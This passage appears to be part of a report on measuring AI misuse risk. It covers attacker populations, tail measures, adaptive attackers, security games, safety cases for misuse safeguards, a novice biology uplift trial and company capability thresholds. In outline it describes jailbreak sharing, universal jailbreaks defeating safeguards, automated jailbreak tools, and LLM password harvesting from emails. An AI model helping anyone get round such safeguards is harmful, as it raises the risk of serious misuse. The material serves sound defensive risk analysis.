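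Experience wouldn't settle the question quickly. With model A, the group gets a useful answer in nine years out of ten on average. If the group's execution probability is 0.01, the chance of ten years without an attack is 91 per cent. If it is 0.001, the chance is 99 per cent. After ten years with nine useful answers and no attack, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the execution probability was below about 28 per cent, around 100 times the value at which the ranking changes. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. In this example, the limit would be far too high to help anyone choose a model.

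Better information about attackers' ability would help somewhat. Murray and colleagues describe Righetti and Halstead's estimates of how much AI would raise the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic if it let more science undergraduates make a complex pathogen. Experiments can measure how many undergraduates succeed at parts of such a task, but not how many would want to start an epidemic.

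The baseline is just as important. Suppose the expert group's execution probability is 0.01 with a useful answer and 0.008 without one. The model then adds only 0.002, which is below the switching point, so A is safer. Ignoring what the group could do alone would make B look safer.

The example supports neither side of the dispute over attackers. Chen and colleagues recommend testing that reflects real threats instead of hypothetical worst cases. But 1,000 attempts drawn at random from this population would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including any from the expert group. The test would accurately represent most attackers but almost always miss the largest source of harm. A developer who tested only against experts, however, would choose B even if the experts hardly ever carried anything out.

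### Ranges of estimates

One response to an unknown number is to report a range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for each term, then discussed their answers and revised them. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from the resulting distributions to produce a range for the total harm.

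The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probability of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues also had little public data on attackers and their attempts, because criminals don't publish such information and victims often keep quiet. The quantities that jailbreak tests leave out are therefore also the hardest to estimate.

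Murray and colleagues used language models in the role of experts to make the estimates for the other eight scenarios. For the scenario that people had also estimated, the models' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In two of the nine scenarios, including espionage by the most capable attackers, the expected harm was lower with current AI than without it. The models' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowered the average even where the models predicted little change. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

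In the two-model example, if the expert group's execution probability is between 0.001 and 0.01, expected harm is 291 to 1,101 for A and 360 to 810 for B. The same unknown probability affects both models, so it makes more sense to look at the difference between them at each value than to compare the ranges, which overlap almost completely. At 0.001, choosing B adds 69 units of expected harm, and at 0.01, choosing A adds 291.

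Someone who considers both values possible should therefore choose B unless they are more than about 81 per cent confident in the lower one. Reporting a range is useful because people who can't agree on an exact execution probability may still agree on whether their confidence is above or below 81 per cent. The range still involves guesswork, and it would mislead them if it left out the true value.

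### Measures of the worst outcomes

An average can also hide the difference between steady small losses and an occasional disaster. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because that definition treats a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance as equal whenever the products match. They preferred to list every scenario with its probability and consequence. From this list, an analyst can plot the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage.

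Such a curve would show that A does better at lower levels of damage and B at higher levels. In a year without an expert attack, which describes more than 99 per cent of years for both models, the average harm is 201 with A and 310 with B. The chance of an attack that does 100,000 units of damage is 0.9 per cent a year with A and 0.5 per cent with B. The totals of 1,101 for A and 810 for B don't show this difference.

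A tail measure covers only the worst outcomes, for instance by reporting the chance that harm exceeds some limit. Aviation regulators already set such limits. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In the cyber report, they suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a certain level of harm to an average.

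With a limit of 100,000 units, evaluators can rank A and B without estimating the expert group's execution probability, because B is better whatever that probability is. For example, if it falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to 0.09 per cent with A and 0.05 per cent with B. Evaluators would still need the estimate to decide whether either model was safe enough to release.

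The ranking is stable because only the experts affect this measure. A model C that helped every casual user and every criminal, but helped the expert group only 49 per cent of the time, would have a 0.49 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, slightly lower than B's. A developer who used only the tail measure would choose C, even though its expected harm would be 100 + 1,000 + 490 = 1,590, nearly twice B's.

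*SHARP* (2026) applies measures of this kind to social harm from language models. It treats harm as varying across a fixed set of prompts and emphasises the worst failures because a good average can conceal them. The same approach could show which malicious requests a safeguard handles worst. However, it can only reveal failures on prompts in the set, so the set would need to include a realistic version of the expert group's request.

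Extreme losses are also hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked for uncertainty about average values, which they acknowledge probably underestimates the total risk when extreme losses are relatively common. They recommend modelling those losses separately. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' average for total harm was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, so a minority of very large estimates determined the result.

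### Reporting each group separately

A developer could also publish the success rate for each group and leave out the total. The rates are 1, 20 and 90 per cent for model A, and 10, 30 and 50 per cent for model B. Testers can measure these rates, at least roughly, without guessing how many experts exist or how often they act. The rates also show what to improve. A's developer should work on resistance to experts, while B's developer could probably stop many casual users by blocking copied prompts.

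Separate figures don't show which model is safer overall, though. Anyone choosing between A and B must still decide how much the expert group matters. If they accept the other numbers in the example and choose B to minimise expected harm, they are implicitly assuming an execution probability above 0.0027. It would be better to publish each group's success rate together with the probability at which the choice switches from A to B, so that readers can see which assumption determines the choice and dispute it.

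This also works only if the groups stay reasonably separate. A criminal who buys an expert's jailbreak may succeed as often as the expert does, and attackers may switch methods when a safeguard stops them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a related simplification by ignoring that a higher chance of success may attract more attackers.

Finally, the list may omit the most dangerous group. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers who use AI to attack equipment at a uranium processing plant. If nobody like that attempts it today, the baseline is zero, and any percentage increase still gives an unrealistic estimate of zero. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of and giving it a probability like any other. They note that we always have one piece of evidence about this category: nothing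 in it has happened yet. But a few years of widespread chatbot use without such an attack are very weak evidence about attacks expected once a century.

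## Attackers who respond to the defence

The weighted measures so far share the weakness of treating the attacker population as fixed. A developer estimates the weights w(a), improves the safeguards and then recalculates with the same weights. But when a trick stops working, some attackers will try another.

Suppose 80 per cent of attackers use route 1, which works half the time, and 20 per cent use route 2, which works 40 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is:

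0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48

The developer then cuts the success rate of route 1 to 5 per cent. With the old weights, the overall rate falls to 12 per cent. If everyone on route 1 moves to route 2, it falls only to 40 per cent. The developer expected to prevent three quarters of the successes and has prevented a sixth. If a share m of the route 1 users move, the overall rate is:

0.12 + 0.28m

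When m is 1, the population-weighted measure equals the worst case, because everyone uses the best route left. A developer who expected all attackers to switch to it could test the strongest attack and ignore the weights. Adaptive attacks in testing imitate how a skilled attacker would respond to a defence, but they don't measure how many people would respond that way.

The 40 per cent figure also depends on newcomers to route 2 being as good at it as the people already there. If the newcomers succeed only 15 per cent of the time, the overall success rate after everyone moves is 20 per cent.

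### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk analysts had a similar dispute about terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds and consequence is the damage. Expected harm has the same structure. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three terms and that its scores can't show how best to divide a budget. He also thought analysts should not estimate an intelligent opponent's actions directly, since the opponent adapts to new information. He preferred two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

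Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrated the problem of correlation with an invented record of 2,111 attacks:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

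Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with B as with A. In the bottom row, A seems to work four times as often as B only because elite attackers nearly always use A. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If every attacker switched to B and kept the success rates in the table, the number of successes would rise from 615 to about 1,029.

A company's records of jailbreaks could mislead it in the same way. One prompt may have a high success rate because experts favour it, while a better prompt has a low success rate because beginners use it badly.

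The example doesn't explain why elite attackers nearly always choose A if they know that B works nine times out of ten. Perhaps A takes fewer resources or does more damage. In that case, pushing them towards B could reduce the total harm even though more attacks succeed. The table therefore proves that pooled success rates can't predict the effect of a defence, but not that defending against A would be a mistake.

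Ezell, who had defended the formula, complained that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real terrorism problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They were right about the logic, though a counterexample can't show how often the formula fails in practice.

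Attackers can also do research before they choose a plan. This is especially easy with a chatbot, because they can try a prompt before relying on it. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from plan B to 100,000 and leave plan A unchanged, or reduce the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

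An attacker who can't learn any more will choose B. Defending only against B then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the budget. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't. The expected deaths become:

defend against B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

split the budget: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000

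Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence that minimises the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might know. The worse of these two cases results in 180,000 deaths if the defender concentrates on B and 144,000 if the defender splits the budget, so splitting is better. This is worst-case reasoning about what the attacker knows and chooses, and it doesn't assume that the attacker has unlimited skill.

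### Modelling the attacker's choice

A Stackelberg security game is a two-level model of this kind. The defender commits to a randomised plan, and the attacker studies the plan before picking a target. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, describe uses that include road checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and patrols by the US Coast Guard. They also work through an example with four targets and two guards. The first two columns below are theirs, and the expected payoffs follow from the values they give for each target:

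| Target | Chance of a guard | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | −4.7 |

The attacker has no reason to prefer any target. By convention, analysts assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is best for the defender, here target 1, so the defender expects to lose 0.5. They usually justify this by pointing out that the defender could guard target 1 slightly less, which would make the attacker prefer it. If the attacker chose at random, the defender would lose 2.1 on average. An attacker who wanted to do as much damage as possible would choose target 4, and the defender would lose 4.7.

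So a perfectly rational attacker won't necessarily try to do the most harm. A fraudster wants money and may have no interest in the most harmful thing a chatbot could help with. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) criticises game theory for "pessimistic and expensive" solutions that assume the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. In this example, the convention about ties makes the solution too optimistic instead.

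Models of imperfectly rational attackers fill the gap between a fixed population and one in which everybody finds the best route. Sinha and colleagues give a rule in which attackers are more likely to choose attractive targets and less likely to choose well-defended ones. Adapted to routes with success rates sᵢ, the rule is:

share of attackers on route i ∝ exp(b·sᵢ + aᵢ)

Here aᵢ covers everything else that draws people to a route, such as habit or convenience, and b measures how strongly they respond to its success rate. If b is zero, the shares never change. If b is very large, almost everyone takes the most successful route. For any value of b, we can choose the aᵢ so that the rule gives the original 80/20 split. After the developer fixes route 1, the rule then predicts:

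| b | Share still on route 1 | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 12% |
| 2 | 62% | 18% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 4% | 39% |
| Very large | 0% | 40% |

All five rows fit the data from before the fix equally well, because b can be observed only when success rates change. So even a perfect survey of current attackers can't show how they will respond to a fix.

A simpler version, called quantal response, leaves out the aᵢ and assumes that people choose according to expected payoff but make mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used it to plan where to put decoys on two simulated computer networks. The plans did better than standard Stackelberg plans in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, and in 25 further variations of the game. The gains ranged from 46 to 175 per cent.

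Most of the new plans' advantage came from ties, where several machines were equally attractive to the attacker. The standard plan relied on the attacker choosing the one that was best for the defender. Rahman and colleagues had expected the advantage to come from spreading the decoys more widely. The most damaging attacker in the simulations was moderately confused rather than perfect. No real attackers took part, so the results are evidence about which plans tolerate wrong assumptions, not about how people behave.

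In April 2011, the Coast Guard began using a quantal response model called PROTECT to schedule patrols in Boston. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and beyond* (2012) reports that, in simulations, PROTECT's patrol plans were much more robust to added uncertainty than plans designed for a fully rational attacker.

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced another approach, adversarial risk analysis. As Banks and colleagues explain it, an analyst working for the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals, resources, beliefs and ways of reasoning. A computer draws many possible attackers from these probabilities and calculates what each would do. The analyst then chooses the defence with the best average result. Some simulated attackers may act at random, while others think about what the defender expects them to do. Studies find that people in most settings rarely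 go beyond two steps of such reasoning.

The analyst can also consider several models of the attacker and revise their probabilities as evidence arrives, as Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016) show in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*. In the two-route example, suppose that 20 per cent of attackers will use route 2 after the fix under one model and 90 per cent under another, and that the analyst initially considers the two models equally likely. The probability that the next three attackers all use route 2 is 0.2³ = 0.008 under the first model and 0.9³ = 0.729 under the second. If all three do use it, the second model becomes about 99 per cent likely. This calculation assumes that the three attackers chose independently. If they all copied the same forum post, their choices are closer to one observation than three.

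### How success spreads

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, pointed out that most research on adversarial examples treats each attack as a fresh attempt, although a real attacker can find one mistake and repeat it. Suppose an image classifier gets 2 per cent of ordinary pictures wrong and an attacker may make 10,000 attempts. The attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake and can then submit the same picture for the rest of the 10,000 attempts, which raises the classifier's error rate to about 99.5 per cent.

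Reducing the error rate helps less than one might expect. To keep the attacker's overall success rate to 5 per cent, the classifier could make only about one mistake in 10,000 ordinary pictures. Goodfellow suggested that models should keep changing after release, so that attackers can't keep using the same mistake. Developers do this slowly and by hand when they block each new jailbreak as it appears.

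The same applies when different people make the later attempts. Suppose each of 1,000 attackers has a 1 per cent chance of inventing a jailbreak. About ten succeed if they keep their discoveries to themselves, but if they share them, almost certainly all 1,000 can. Sharing therefore raises the average towards the worst case, though it takes time. In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites.

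An automated tool can help a beginner more than a copied prompt can. It can try many known jailbreaks on a few questions, find which works best on a particular model and use it for the rest, so people without expertise can get results that once required an expert. In the earlier example of 990 copiers and ten experts, a patch reduced the expected number of successful attackers from 901 to about 20. If a tenth of the copiers get a tool that always works, the number rises to about 118. The patch is still very useful, but a forecast based on the old mix of skills would be too low by a factor of about six.

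AI can also make unprofitable attacks pay, as in the earlier example of guessing bank passwords from dogs' names. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal who looks for flaws in software:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

They note that attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Suppose the criminal makes $1 per user. An attack on the large program costs $1 million and makes a $9 million profit. An attack on the small one costs $20,000 and loses $10,000, so nobody attempts it. If a language model cuts that cost to $2,000, the attack makes an $8,000 profit. Attacking 1,000 such programs would then make $8 million, nearly as much as attacking the large one.

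A developer who took weights from a record of attacks before the cost fell would give attacks on small programs a weight of zero.

Safeguards can make attacks unprofitable without being unbreakable. If getting around a model's refusals adds $10,000 to the cost of attacking each small program, the criminal loses $2,000 on each attack. But if the criminal can buy one universal jailbreak for $10,000 and use it on all 1,000 programs, it adds only $10 to the cost of each attack, and the attacks are profitable again.

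Carlini and colleagues tested one part of this argument on half a million emails from Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of its finds were correct. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70 per cent correct. The model cost roughly $60 to $100 and the tool cost $1.50. They estimated that the model was worth the extra money to a thief who could make more than 40 cents from each password. They also expected criminals to search each victim's messages for blackmail material, which used to take too much human work to do on a large scale. They thought the cost of running the models would keep falling.

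### When attackers don't switch

Many attackers may never change routes, because switching takes effort. Suppose a success is worth V to someone on route 1, and learning route 2 costs k. For a single attempt, switching pays only if:

0.40V − k > 0.05V, or k < 0.35V

Someone who values a scam letter at $10 would spend up to $3.50 to learn the new route, while someone who expects to make $1,000 from ransomware would spend up to $350. The formula fits hobbyists poorly because they may enjoy looking for a new jailbreak more than using it.

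Some attackers give up altogether. If half of the route 1 users stop and the other half switch, 60 of the original 100 attackers remain and 24 of them succeed, compared with 48 before the fix. The success rate among the remaining attackers is still 40 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that rate would miss most of the benefit.

Deterrence depends partly on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow gives the example of a person who wears patterned glasses to fool the face-recognition camera at a secure building. A guard may arrest anyone the camera rejects, so a low error rate discourages people from trying. But if the same software is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and test the glasses at home. Chatbot users who risk losing an account fall somewhere between these two cases.

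However, successful attacks can become more likely even as attempts become less likely. In the example with plans A and B, Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out whether either plan will work. This attacker gives up if both would fail, so the chance of an attack drops from 100 to 72 per cent. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk to the defender. But all of those attacks succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an attacker who does no research and chooses B.

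Even a temporary benefit can be worth having. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a day in the two-route example, and route 1 users take an average of 30 days to switch. Compared with immediate switching, the delay prevents:

1,000 × 0.28 × 30 = 8,400 successes

If they take one day on average, the delay prevents only 280 successes. In both cases, the fix also prevents 80 successes a day while route 2 stays at 40 per cent.

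Spam filters, such as the one for misspelt words that Gilmer and colleagues praised, are also worth running because each update forces spammers to spend time on something new. Email providers have kept updating their filters for decades, and they can be slow about it because one more advertisement in an inbox does little harm. This supports patching AI systems against scam letters, but it is a poor reason to rely on patches against biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic.

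### Measuring how fast attackers switch

To estimate m and the speed of switching, a developer would have to follow the same people before and after a new safeguard. The developer would record whether each blocked person repeated the old attempt, tried another route or stopped, and how many days passed before their next success. The developer could also turn the safeguard on for a random half of accounts first. The other half would show how many people change methods or lose interest without the safeguard, although people in the two groups might share prompts, which would distort the comparison.

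The main difficulty is that someone who disappears may have given up, opened a new account or gone to another company. The developer may also be worse at recognising an attacker's new method than the old one. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 people, of whom 60 switch methods and 40 stop. If the developer detects only half of those who switch, 70 people seem to have stopped. Companies could correct some of these errors by linking new accounts to banned ones and comparing records with each other. Even without account data, recording when a new prompt appears on different forums would show how quickly discoveries spread.

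Researchers have studied this kind of learning in poaching, where frequent attacks provide plenty of data. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2016) describes a model in which attackers return to the kinds of places where they succeeded and avoid those where they failed. The model scores each place in each round as successes minus failures, divided by the number of attacks, then averages the scores over all rounds.

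This model predicts that attackers will switch routes after a short delay. Route 1 scores 0 before the fix, when its success rate is 50 per cent, and −0.9 afterwards. Route 2 always scores −0.2. After four rounds at 0 and one at −0.9, the average for route 1 is −0.18, so attackers still prefer it. After a second round at −0.9, the average falls to −0.3 and they prefer route 2. An attacker with a longer history of success on route 1 would take longer to switch.

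De Nittis and Trovò also describe a method for learning how attackers choose targets from their responses to only three defence plans. It assumes the attackers follow a stable rule and that every target gets a reasonable share of the attacks. A developer might collect enough data to use a similar method for scam letters or ordinary malware, where people try often and the safeguards change often. Attempts to get help with a biological weapon are probably too rare to provide enough data.

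## The attackers assumed in safety cases and company policies

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before they know how attackers will respond to its safeguards. A company can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose chatbot could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold.

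The attacker in this example is a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The case therefore doesn't cover experts, or scammers who need a single letter. The developer has to use tests of the model's abilities to argue separately that the model couldn't add much risk in any other way.

### From testers' hours to yearly harm

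The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Skilled testers try to get answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards) and records the time each tester has spent.
3. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so testers keep their accounts and take a time penalty instead. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.
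4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that is due to the AI system. To calculate it, let p_pre(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t with the unprotected model, and p_post(t) the chance with safeguards. Q is the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day without safeguards. Then:

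p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

If a novice would need 30 days with the unprotected model and the safeguards add 60, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 90 days. The expected harm in a year is:

R = a D ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again for a world without the model, using p_none(t), the chance of success without AI. The difference is the risk the model adds. (The printed formula for a world without the model contains p_pre instead of p_none, which must be a mistake.)

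Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10 per cent chance of causing the harm. With invented numbers for how long the work takes and how many people would keep going, the model gives:

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who would spend that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.1 |
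| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1 |

The unprotected model adds 0.98 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.08. The safeguards therefore remove about 92 per cent of the added risk, even though anyone who spends 60 days attacking them will bypass them.

A universal jailbreak would remove most of this benefit. If someone publishes one that works on every request, E(r) falls almost to zero for everybody and the number of successes rises towards one a year. The rise takes time because novices still have to do the rest of the work. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer in their example promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk rise, soon enough in that simulation. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone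 cause the harm in a few days.

### Measured and judged inputs

Testers measure only a small part of this model:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Testers' results, extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | A second team's results, which experts adjust for illegal methods |
| Success with the unprotected model, and requests per day | Experts' estimates from tests of the model's abilities |
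| Success without AI | Experts' judgement |
| Attempts a year | Experts' judgement |
| How long novices keep trying | Experts' judgement |
| Damage per success | Experts' judgement |
| Date of a universal jailbreak | The developer picks a date for the simulation |

In the example, if 20 per cent of novices rather than 5 per cent would spend 90 days, the safeguarded model adds 0.38 successes a year, almost five times as many as before. More testing of the safeguards would not reveal which share is right.

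For the first input, strong testers represent a real population of novices. According to the safety case, the testers are more competent on average than individual novices, have at least as many resources and earn large sums for succeeding. If they need 60 days, most novices should need at least as long. This is the covering argument for worst-case testing, but it works better here because the time testers need can distinguish between systems that all fail eventually. The testers represent only the novices' skill, so experts still have to estimate how many novices there are and how persistent they are.

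But a good tester may not do better than thousands of users who share what they find. Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent, an assumption that fails if one person's jailbreak reaches all the others. To address this, they propose continuing to test after release and letting testers search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as novices could. Their hypothetical developer also pays people who report jailbreaks.

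Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious. An overly cautious version would keep raising false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Companies have done little modelling of this kind so far, though the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to explore ways to estimate the remaining risk from tests of safeguards.

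### A trial with novices

A randomised trial can replace some of the experts' guesses about success with data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers let 76 of them use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

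The main test was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

In the safety case's terms, the internet group provides one point on the curve p_none(t) and the AI group provides one point on p_pre(t), both at 156 hours (39 four-hour sessions). If 100 novices spent that long on these tasks, we would expect about 6.6 successes without AI and between 1.6 and 17 with it, treating the 6.6 per cent as exact. The trial doesn't measure E(r), because there were no classifiers to get past. It also doesn't measure how long attackers would keep trying, because the researchers paid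 participants by the hour.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The success rate at growing cells was 68.8 per cent with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The time saved matters for the safety case, which assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

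The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. By a standard calculation, it would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6 per cent success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for higher success rates. In a companion survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records also expected higher rates, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Safety cases rely on similar judgements, which this example suggests can be badly wrong. Overestimating success with AI makes a safety case more cautious, but overestimating success without it makes the model appear to add less risk than it does.

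The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require anyone to carry out the whole process, so the 6.6 per cent isn't the chance that a novice could make a weapon. Someone with $30,000 would have to arrange the laboratory and materials themselves and complete every step in full.

The results don't apply to experts either. Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, which novices had little chance of noticing. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot such errors and ask better questions, so experts might gain more from the same model. Newer models may also help novices more. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of the study, and the results appeared six months after the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

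### The attackers in company policies

Company policies cover both novices and experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new ones. The attacker at CB-2 is a well-funded team, for instance one with millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Anthropic assumes a realistic attacker even at this higher threshold, since it says in a footnote that it has in mind teams that are "realistic for real-world threat actors".

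OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") to create known threats. It has Critical capability if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or can complete the work without human help. OpenAI (2026) says this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

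These thresholds are less exact than they look. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the High threshold doesn't say whether a model has to enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among 100,000 novices who want a weapon, that could mean ten people or all 100,000. Anthropic's "significantly" is vague in the same way. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues can estimate how much a model helps, but someone still has to decide how much help is unacceptable.

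The policies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's example baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Hong and colleagues used the internet of 2025 without AI. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could seem harmless because it is only slightly more helpful than the last.

OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds describe what a model can do without specifying an attacker. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It can reach Critical by carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given "only a high level desired goal". The user's hacking skill hardly matters then, so a beginner with a working jailbreak could be as dangerous as a professional. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It had assessed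 earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Like the rest of the framework, these levels cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so they exclude ordinary scam letters.

Changing the description of the attacker can change whether a model reaches a threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the 2026 revision, which Anthropic calls a clarification, the question is whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. A model that saved an expert-backed team months of work but couldn't replace a world-leading specialist might reach the old threshold but not the new one.

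Applying the thresholds to a model also takes judgement. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it gave specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the Virology Capabilities Test among its CB-1 evaluations. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write this test's questions in technical language, although people often use the scores to predict how useful a model would be to novices.

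Assuming a stronger attacker doesn't automatically commit a company to stronger safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic's policy recommends that every developer make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A single successful jailbreak wouldn't contradict that. For CB-2, it recommends that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. However, these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them alone. For CB-2, the company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses.

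The UK's AISI leaves the choice of attacker to the developer. In its principles, it asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and then decide whether all of this is sufficient. In its example, a rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model" for them. Taken literally, this covers every user, including experts as good as AISI's own, who have broken every system they tested. The requirement is achievable only if the developer also names the threat actors it has in mind, as AISI advises.

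### Weaker safeguards for trusted users

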